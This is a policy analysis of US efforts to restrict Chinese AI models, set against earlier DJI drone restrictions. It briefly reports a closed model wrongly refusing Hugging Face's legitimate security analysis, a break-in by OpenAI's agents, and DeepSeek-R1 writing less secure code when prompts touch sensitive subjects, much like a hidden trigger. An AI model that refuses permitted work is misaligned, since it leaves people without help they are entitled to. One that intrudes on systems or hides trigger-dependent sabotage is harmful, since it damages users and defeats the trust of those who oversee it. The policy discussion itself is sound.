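The USCC has taken evidence on DJI's market share, but its main arguments about Chinese AI do not depend on the drone comparison. The chairmen worry mostly about what Chinese models could do inside the American economy, while Luong focuses on how China benefits from their widespread use.

Luong describes two feedback loops. In the first, Chinese developers publish their models, others adapt them, and the improvements help produce better models. By the end of 2025, developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen family, more than for any Western model family. ByteDance adapted a Qwen model to caption videos, and the result became the most downloaded model on the sharing site Hugging Face.

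The second loop involves factories, logistics companies and robots. Cheap models make it easier to use AI there, which generates data that developers cannot collect from the internet. They can use this data to improve the models, which makes further use worthwhile. One factory in Guangdong used data from its cameras to improve quality inspection, cutting equipment repair rates by 20% and saving more than 1 million renminbi (about $140,000) a year. Small specialised models are enough for much of this work, so Luong argues that US controls on advanced chips do little to slow it.

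DJI would be a reasonable example of this argument, because access to Shenzhen's factories helped it improve its drones faster than its American rivals could. But the policy lesson differs from the chairmen's. A ban on Chinese models in the United States might weaken the first loop by reducing the number of developers who adapt them, but it would barely affect the second, which operates mostly inside China. Luong also concedes that the second loop has limits. Chinese data law restricts sharing, and a co-founder of the developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, has called the country's high-quality data "fragmented and scattered".

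The staff paper is also more cautious than the House report about Beijing's motives. The chairmen call open-weight distribution a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent. Luong leaves open whether China chose openness or adapted to its shortage of chips, and attributes the low prices partly to Chinese customers' reluctance to pay for software. If Luong is right, cheap Chinese models would probably have spread even without a plan to create dependence.

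The Commission returned to the subject on November 18, 2026, two days before the chairmen published their report. Chapter 7 of the USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) covers how China acquires and uses data, and chapter 8 covers its attempt to control every layer of AI technology, from chips to models. The Commission recommends independent security assessments and time-limited permission for designated uses of Chinese open-weight models that involve critical infrastructure, national security or sensitive personal data, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). It also recommends better disclosure of where models come from.

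The Commission's proposal is closer to licensing than to a ban. A Chinese model could pass its assessment, whereas the chairmen would exclude the model from federal and high-risk work unless it got a waiver. The Commission also proposes stopping data brokers from transferring sensitive personal data to people under the jurisdiction of China or other foreign adversaries, even with the consumer's consent. Using fewer Chinese models would not stop these transfers.

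The Commission has been more willing to recommend restrictions on physical products. Its 2024 annual report recommended that Congress consider limiting or banning imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and of grid equipment that suppliers can service or monitor remotely. In 2025 it called for new restrictions on Chinese energy storage systems with remote monitoring, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. These products are more like drones than downloaded models are, because they are hardware and their manufacturers may stay connected to them. The recommendation on humanoid robots also came early in the chairmen's sense, because few American businesses used them in 2024.

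### Existing and proposed limits on Chinese AI

Texas barred DeepSeek's app from state-issued devices within two weeks of the release of the company's R1 model in January 2025, and New York and Virginia followed in February. In an April 2025 report, the House China committee accused DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China and recommended that Congress stop federal agencies from buying or using any Chinese AI model, as CyberScoop reported.

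| Measure | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, New York and Virginia device bans, early 2025 | State orders | DeepSeek on state government devices |
| No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, February 2025 | Bill | DeepSeek's app on federal devices |
| House report on DeepSeek, April 2025 | Proposal | Federal purchase and use of Chinese models |
| No Adversarial AI Act, June 2025 | Bill | Federal purchase and use of AI from foreign adversaries, with exceptions such as research |
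| Fiscal 2026 defence act, December 2025 | Law | DeepSeek's AI on Pentagon systems and in contractors' work for the Pentagon |
| Open-model bill, September 2026 | Bill | Promotion of US open models and publicity about the risks of Chinese ones |
| USCC annual report, November 2026 | Proposal | Assessment and time-limited approval for designated uses |
| House chairmen's report, November 2026 | Proposal | Federal systems and contract work, and high-risk infrastructure |

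The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes the September bill. In November 2026, the chairmen were still asking for a ban on federal use, which suggests no government-wide law was in force. The only federal law in the table applies to the Pentagon and its contractors.

Restrictions on Chinese AI so far resemble the early DJI restrictions, in that governments first limited their own use and did not restrict private buyers. The chairmen's warning about a late response therefore applies mainly to private companies, but their main proposals would restrict only some of what those companies do.

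MacCarthy (2026) points out in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the executive branch has also left open models out of a voluntary safety review for new AI systems. He attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign led by the chipmaker Nvidia and a startup lobby group. The exclusion appears to cover both American and Chinese models.

### Replies from Democrats, industry and China

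Only the two Republican chairmen signed the November report, but Democrats have supported some of the narrower measures. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the China committee, co-sponsored the No Adversarial AI Act with Moolenaar. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, helped introduce the bill on government devices. Both bills concern the government's own use of AI, so this support does not show that Democrats would accept limits on private companies.

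None of the three companies in the inquiry immediately responded to Smalley's request for comment on the report. Earlier in 2026, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had dismissed concerns about Chinese models, saying that "open-source models that are excellent should be used", according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. Nvidia gains when more companies use these models because it sells the chips that run them.

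The AI developer Anthropic has the opposite commercial interest because its closed models compete with the Chinese ones. It opposes a "blanket ban on open-weights models" but supports measures to prevent Chinese companies from distilling American models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models* argues that such a policy could ban Chinese models on the basis of unproven allegations while approving American and European ones. The security agencies' September advisory makes the allegations more credible, but evidence that a developer copied an American model does not show that its own model is dangerous to use.

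China responded to the DoorDash letter through state media rather than through officials. In Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), industry experts said that the lawmakers wanted to curb the adoption of Chinese AI for political reasons and would raise costs for American companies and consumers. Beijing also appears to distrust the USCC. In *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), published by the Shanghai news site 观察者网, the analyst Denis Simon said that China regards the Commission as a participant in policy rather than a neutral investigator.

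The chairmen acknowledge that American developers have yet to offer an open model that matches Chinese models' combination of price, performance and flexibility, so they want a national effort to build one. Until that effort succeeds, companies that give up Chinese models will have to pay more or accept a weaker product, much as police departments did when they gave up DJI's drones.

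## Which drone restrictions could work on AI models and devices

A DJI drone is a physical device with a radio, while a Chinese AI model can reach Americans in at least five forms. Moonshot's Kimi, for example, is available as a phone app and through an API, which lets other software send requests to the model on servers in China. American companies can also download Kimi's weights (its learned parameters) and run the model on their own servers. Cursor's Composer 2 is a derivative of Kimi, meaning a model made by training Kimi further. Finally, a manufacturer could build Kimi, or a smaller related model, into a robot.

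The table shows what four measures from the DJI case would stop in each form.

| Form | Procurement ban | Entity List entry | Covered List entry | ICTS rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone app | Use on government devices | No ordinary use | Nothing | Distribution and updates in the US |
| API in China | Use by agencies and contractors | Sending controlled technology to the developer without a licence | Nothing | American companies' connections to it |
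| Weights on US servers | Use by agencies and contractors | Nothing | Nothing | Commercial hosting, but not private copies |
| Derivative in a US product | Government use, if the ban covers derivatives and the seller names the base model | Nothing | Nothing | Depends on how the rule defines a derivative |
| Robot | Government purchases | Exports of parts to the maker, but not imports of the robot | New models that emit radio signals | Imports, sales, software and data services |

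### Why the fit differs

A procurement ban adapts best to AI models and devices because it restricts the buyer, so it works on any product the buyer can identify. Its weakness, as with drones, is that private customers can still buy and use the products.

The Covered List is the drone restriction least suited to AI. Downloaded weights emit no radio signal, so they don't need the equipment authorization that the FCC refuses to listed products. Apps don't need it either, even though the phones they run on do. An entry for robots could perhaps cover the model built into them, since the FCC's drone entry includes associated software, but it would not cover Kimi if the owner installed it after buying the robot.

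An ICTS rule comes closest to a ban, and Just Security describes two precedents. In June 2024, Commerce prohibited Kaspersky's antivirus products because Russian law could compel the company to help the intelligence services and its software had privileged access to users' computers. In January 2025, Commerce restricted a whole category, connected-vehicle technology from companies under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. The Kaspersky reasoning applies much better to Kimi's app and API than to its weights, which can run on a server with no connection to Moonshot.

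Commerce could stop a large cloud company from offering Kimi, but it could not recall the copies people already have. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, released in July 2026, requires any company that sells access to the model and has more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Commerce could try to block that agreement. A free download from an American website would be harder to restrict because it involves no contract or payment.

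Commerce has already explored this route, circulating draft rules aimed at Chinese open-source models in the summer of 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped both the draft rules and a proposed order that would have made American hosts guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches.

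### Composer 2 and the problem of derivatives

Cursor made Composer 2 by continuing Kimi K2.5's training and then applying reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The model has 1.04 trillion parameters, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). A Cursor employee said roughly a quarter of the pretraining came from the Kimi base, as The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports. On Cursor's own coding test, Composer 2 scored between two leading American models of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Thinking.

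It is unclear whether a ban on Chinese models would cover Cursor's Composer 2, which was built on technology from Moonshot's Kimi. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, raised the same problem in July 2026, asking how a ban would treat a Chinese model that a US startup had improved. A percentage threshold for counting a model as Chinese would be easy to write but hard to enforce, since regulators would depend on the company's own account of its training. Cursor left Kimi out of its launch announcement, which co-founder Aman Sanger later called "a miss", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*.

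To address relabelling, section 1709 also covers DJI's partners and technology licensees, but the same approach could cover too many companies if Congress applied it to AI. Cursor used Moonshot's Kimi model through Fireworks AI, an American hosting company, under what Moonshot called an authorised commercial partnership. An AI law that copied section 1709's wording might therefore treat Fireworks as an extension of Moonshot. A disclosure rule would avoid this and would also provide the information needed to enforce a procurement ban.

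### What Zhipu's listing leaves open

Commerce considered adding several Chinese AI labs to the Entity List in 2025, according to a source close to the administration. Axios reports that this would have effectively cut off American access without a licence, but Commerce's own guidance contradicts that claim. In its *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025), the department's export-control bureau, BIS, answers "Yes" when asked whether a US company can deal with a listed entity, though it treats such dealings as a "Red Flag" and advises caution. After Huawei's listing, Americans could still import its phones, although BIS (2020) warned that they would need a licence to send one back for repair.

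Zhipu, now Z.ai, has been on the Commerce Department's Entity List since January 2025. Commerce listed it and nine associated companies for advancing China's military modernisation through AI research, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2025). As with DJI, its default is to deny licences for exports to them.

American companies kept using Zhipu's models. Just Security reports that the coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have integrated them. It also reports that Hugging Face successfully used Zhipu's GLM 5.2, on its own infrastructure, to analyse a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Hugging Face had first tried a closed American model, which refused because its safeguards wrongly flagged the request as attempted hacking. The Entity List did not forbid using GLM 5.2, and a ban would have hurt Hugging Face, the victim of the attack.

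The listing could still slow Zhipu by denying it American technology. Zhipu said there would be no "substantial impact". It had an interest in saying so, but TechCentral notes that earlier export rules already limited its access to the best Nvidia chips. About five weeks after the listing, Zhipu created a wholly owned subsidiary, according to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks. Under the November 2025 guidance, a listing does not automatically extend to a separately incorporated subsidiary, although exporters may not use one as a front.

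After officials accused Moonshot of copying American models, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table," according to Lawfare. An Entity List entry alone would leave the weights of Moonshot's Kimi models as available as those of Zhipu, which is already on the list. Sanctions could go much further and forbid Americans to deal with the company at all.

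### Matching risks to forms

Data collection and sudden loss of access are mainly risks of using the app and the API. Restricting the app and the API would address both risks directly, while banning weights that run on American servers would do little about either.

Running a Chinese model locally does not remove the slant in its answers, because the slant is in the weights. A locally hosted model may still deny that the Tiananmen Square massacre happened, and Estonia's foreign intelligence service found DeepSeek-R1 distorting facts about the Baltic states, according to Just Security. Further training can change a model's answers, but a buyer would have to test whether it had. The slant matters a great deal in a history tutor but very little in a program that sorts invoices, which is a reason to base rules on how a model is used.

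Hidden behaviour is the hardest risk to rule out. The security firm CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities when prompts mentioned subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. This resembles a hidden trigger, but it could be a side effect of training the model to avoid those subjects. Running the model on an American server would not fix this. Tests can find such behaviour only if testers think to try the right prompts. Ordinary insecure code and weak resistance to malicious instructions are easier to measure, and both warrant security standards that apply to American models too.

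DJI's Romo robot vacuum shows how a connected device combines several of these risks. An engineer gained access to thousands of them in early 2026 after using an AI coding assistant to work out how his own vacuum communicated with DJI's servers. His vacuum's digital token should have worked only for that device, but an authentication flaw on DJI's side meant the servers accepted it for many others, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* reports that he could watch live video, listen through microphones and see floor plans from vacuums in 24 countries. He reported the flaw through The Verge, and DJI says it has fixed the problem.

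This was a security flaw, not state access. Chinese officials who wanted the same footage could have gone to DJI, which ran the servers, instead of using the flaw. A security standard might have caught the mistake, and would catch the same mistake in an American vacuum. Preventing state access requires limits on who runs the servers or on what the device sends to them. A Covered List entry keeps out new models, whether or not they are secure, but imposes neither limit on vacuums already in people's homes.

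### The First Amendment objection

A ban on published weights would restrict the sharing of information, so it would be more vulnerable in court than a ban on drones. The main precedent comes from the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, challenged export rules that stopped him from publishing encryption code. A federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protected his source code, because cryptographers use such code to express ideas to each other.

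EFF, the digital-rights group that represented Bernstein, argued in 2026 that restricting access to AI models raises the same concerns. It was objecting to export controls on Anthropic's models, but the argument would also apply to Chinese models. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) makes a related argument for protecting the words that models produce.

Rozenshtein (2024) gives the best reply in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. He argues that people write source code partly for other people to read, whereas weights are billions of numbers that even a skilled engineer cannot interpret without running the model or analysing it by computer. Weights work mainly as instructions to a machine. The *Bernstein* ruling also has no legal force, because the court withdrew it for a rehearing and the government settled before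 it took place. In 2001, another appeals court accepted that a DVD-decryption program was speech but still upheld an order against distributing it.

Rozenshtein concedes that users may have a right to run a model, much as the government could not ban the sale of a video game. But he argues that most people do not need the weights because they use closed models or reach models through the cloud. This argument works for a rule that blocks only downloads, but less well for an ICTS rule against hosting, which would remove cloud access too.

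The Supreme Court's TikTok ruling helps the government defend restrictions on apps. The Court found that Congress would have passed the law "based on the data collection justification alone", in a passage that Techdirt's *In Upholding The TikTok Ban, SCOTUS Compromises* (2025) quotes and criticises. It therefore did not have to decide whether concern about foreign control of content was a legitimate ground. That question matters for model weights on an American server, because the data argument is weak there. If the government relied on the model's political slant instead, it would be restricting speech for its content. Published evidence of insecure code would be a safer basis.

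Procurement bans carry less legal risk because the government can usually choose what it buys, but they can still be challenged in court. In 2026, a court temporarily blocked the Pentagon from treating Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. EFF argued that the designation was retaliation for the company's public refusal to let its models be used for autonomous weapons and domestic spying.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC that it was "ultimately impossible" to ban models whose weights are freely available, in an article excerpted in Slashdot's *Lawmakers Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies*. His objection holds for hobbyists and criminals, but a listed company with lawyers and auditors would probably obey a ban it could in theory evade.

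### What the drone restrictions cost and achieved

Florida offers the clearest evidence on cost because it stopped its public agencies from flying Chinese drones at all in April 2023. Critics often say the state grounded $200 million worth of equipment and offered only $25 million to replace it. DroneXL (2025), a trade site that strongly opposes the ban, attributes the $200 million figure to state senator Tom Wright. The Miami Herald describes it as one lawmaker's estimate of what agencies had spent on DJI drones "over the years".

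Purchase records suggest a much smaller sum. The Broward sheriff's office grounded 63 drones that had cost $300,000, and Miami-Dade's police and fire services grounded 41 that had cost more than $200,000 (DroneXL, 2023), or about $5,000 each. At that price, $200 million would have bought 40,000 drones, but DroneXL's *Florida's Costly Transition to American-Made Drones* (2023) counted just over 500 for agencies to replace.

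The replacements cost more. NationGraph puts DJI's Matrice 30T at $11,500 to $13,500 and the comparable X10, from the American company Skydio, at $16,000 to $25,000. Replacing 500 drones at those prices would cost $8 million to $12.5 million, so the state's grants could have covered twice as many. This estimate excludes training, software and spare batteries, and the count of drones may be incomplete. Even so, the usual claim that Florida funded an eighth of the cost is probably wrong.

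Performance was a more serious complaint. At a hearing in March 2023, a police representative told lawmakers that drones from approved makers had failed five times in 18 months, while DJI's had not failed at all, according to Police Magazine (2023). Another agency said an approved drone had caught fire in a deputy's patrol vehicle. These accounts come from unhappy customers and don't include the flight hours needed to calculate a failure rate.

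The drones cleared for government use also cost 8 to 14 times as much as the Interior Department's previous ones and would meet only about 20% of its needs, according to a January 2021 memo reported by DroneLife. That price gap is far larger than the one between the Matrice and the X10, partly because the comparisons involve different aircraft. An earlier memo forecast that by the end of 2020 the department would have carried out only 28% of the controlled burning it could have done with more drones, according to DroneXL (2020).

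That was a forecast by a department that wanted more drones, and later evidence from Congress's audit office, the GAO, is more reliable. GAO's *Federal Lands* (2024) found that Interior's bureaus had trouble replacing ageing drones. Officials told the auditors that some bureaus no longer had enough drones and that using helicopters instead could raise costs and safety risks, according to a passage of the report quoted by Digital Camera World.

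The benefits are harder to measure because there are no public figures on how much spying or disruption the restrictions prevented. They did reduce the federal government's use of Chinese drones, which was their most direct aim. In the private market, DJI kept selling its approved models, and the FCC was still pursuing suspected relabelled DJI drones in July 2026.

American drone makers gained customers. One Florida sheriff's office replaced 16 DJI drones with 18 from Skydio. But when a ban forces buyers to switch, their purchases are poor evidence that the American product has caught up. American drones can also depend on Chinese parts. After China sanctioned Skydio in October 2024, the company told customers that it had lost its battery supplier and would ration batteries to one per drone. The "Buy American" exemption from the FCC's listing still allows some foreign parts.

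### The supply of American open-weight models

American open-weight models also tend to be older than Chinese ones. In March 2026 the venture capitalist Tunguz calculated that the leading American open models averaged eight months old, and the leading Chinese ones seven weeks. When Cursor chose Kimi K2.5, it was eight weeks old, while OpenAI's open model, GPT-OSS, was eight months old. Age is a rough measure of quality, but AI models improve a lot in eight months. In July, Axios still described powerful American alternatives as "limited at best".

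The shortage of open American AI models differs from the shortage in drones, where American companies lacked the factories and suppliers to match DJI. American companies already make some of the strongest AI models but keep most of them closed. They could increase the supply of open models by publishing weights they already have. The obstacle is mainly commercial, because customers who can run a model themselves have less reason to pay its developer for access.

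Closed American models can replace Chinese ones for many tasks, usually at a higher price. They are a poor substitute when a company needs to alter the model, keep its data in-house or do security work that the model's safeguards block, as Hugging Face found. Some companies may be able to replace Chinese models with their own. Cursor is now training models from scratch on SpaceX's hardware and may not need Moonshot's for much longer, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Few of the startups that use Chinese models could afford to train their own from scratch.
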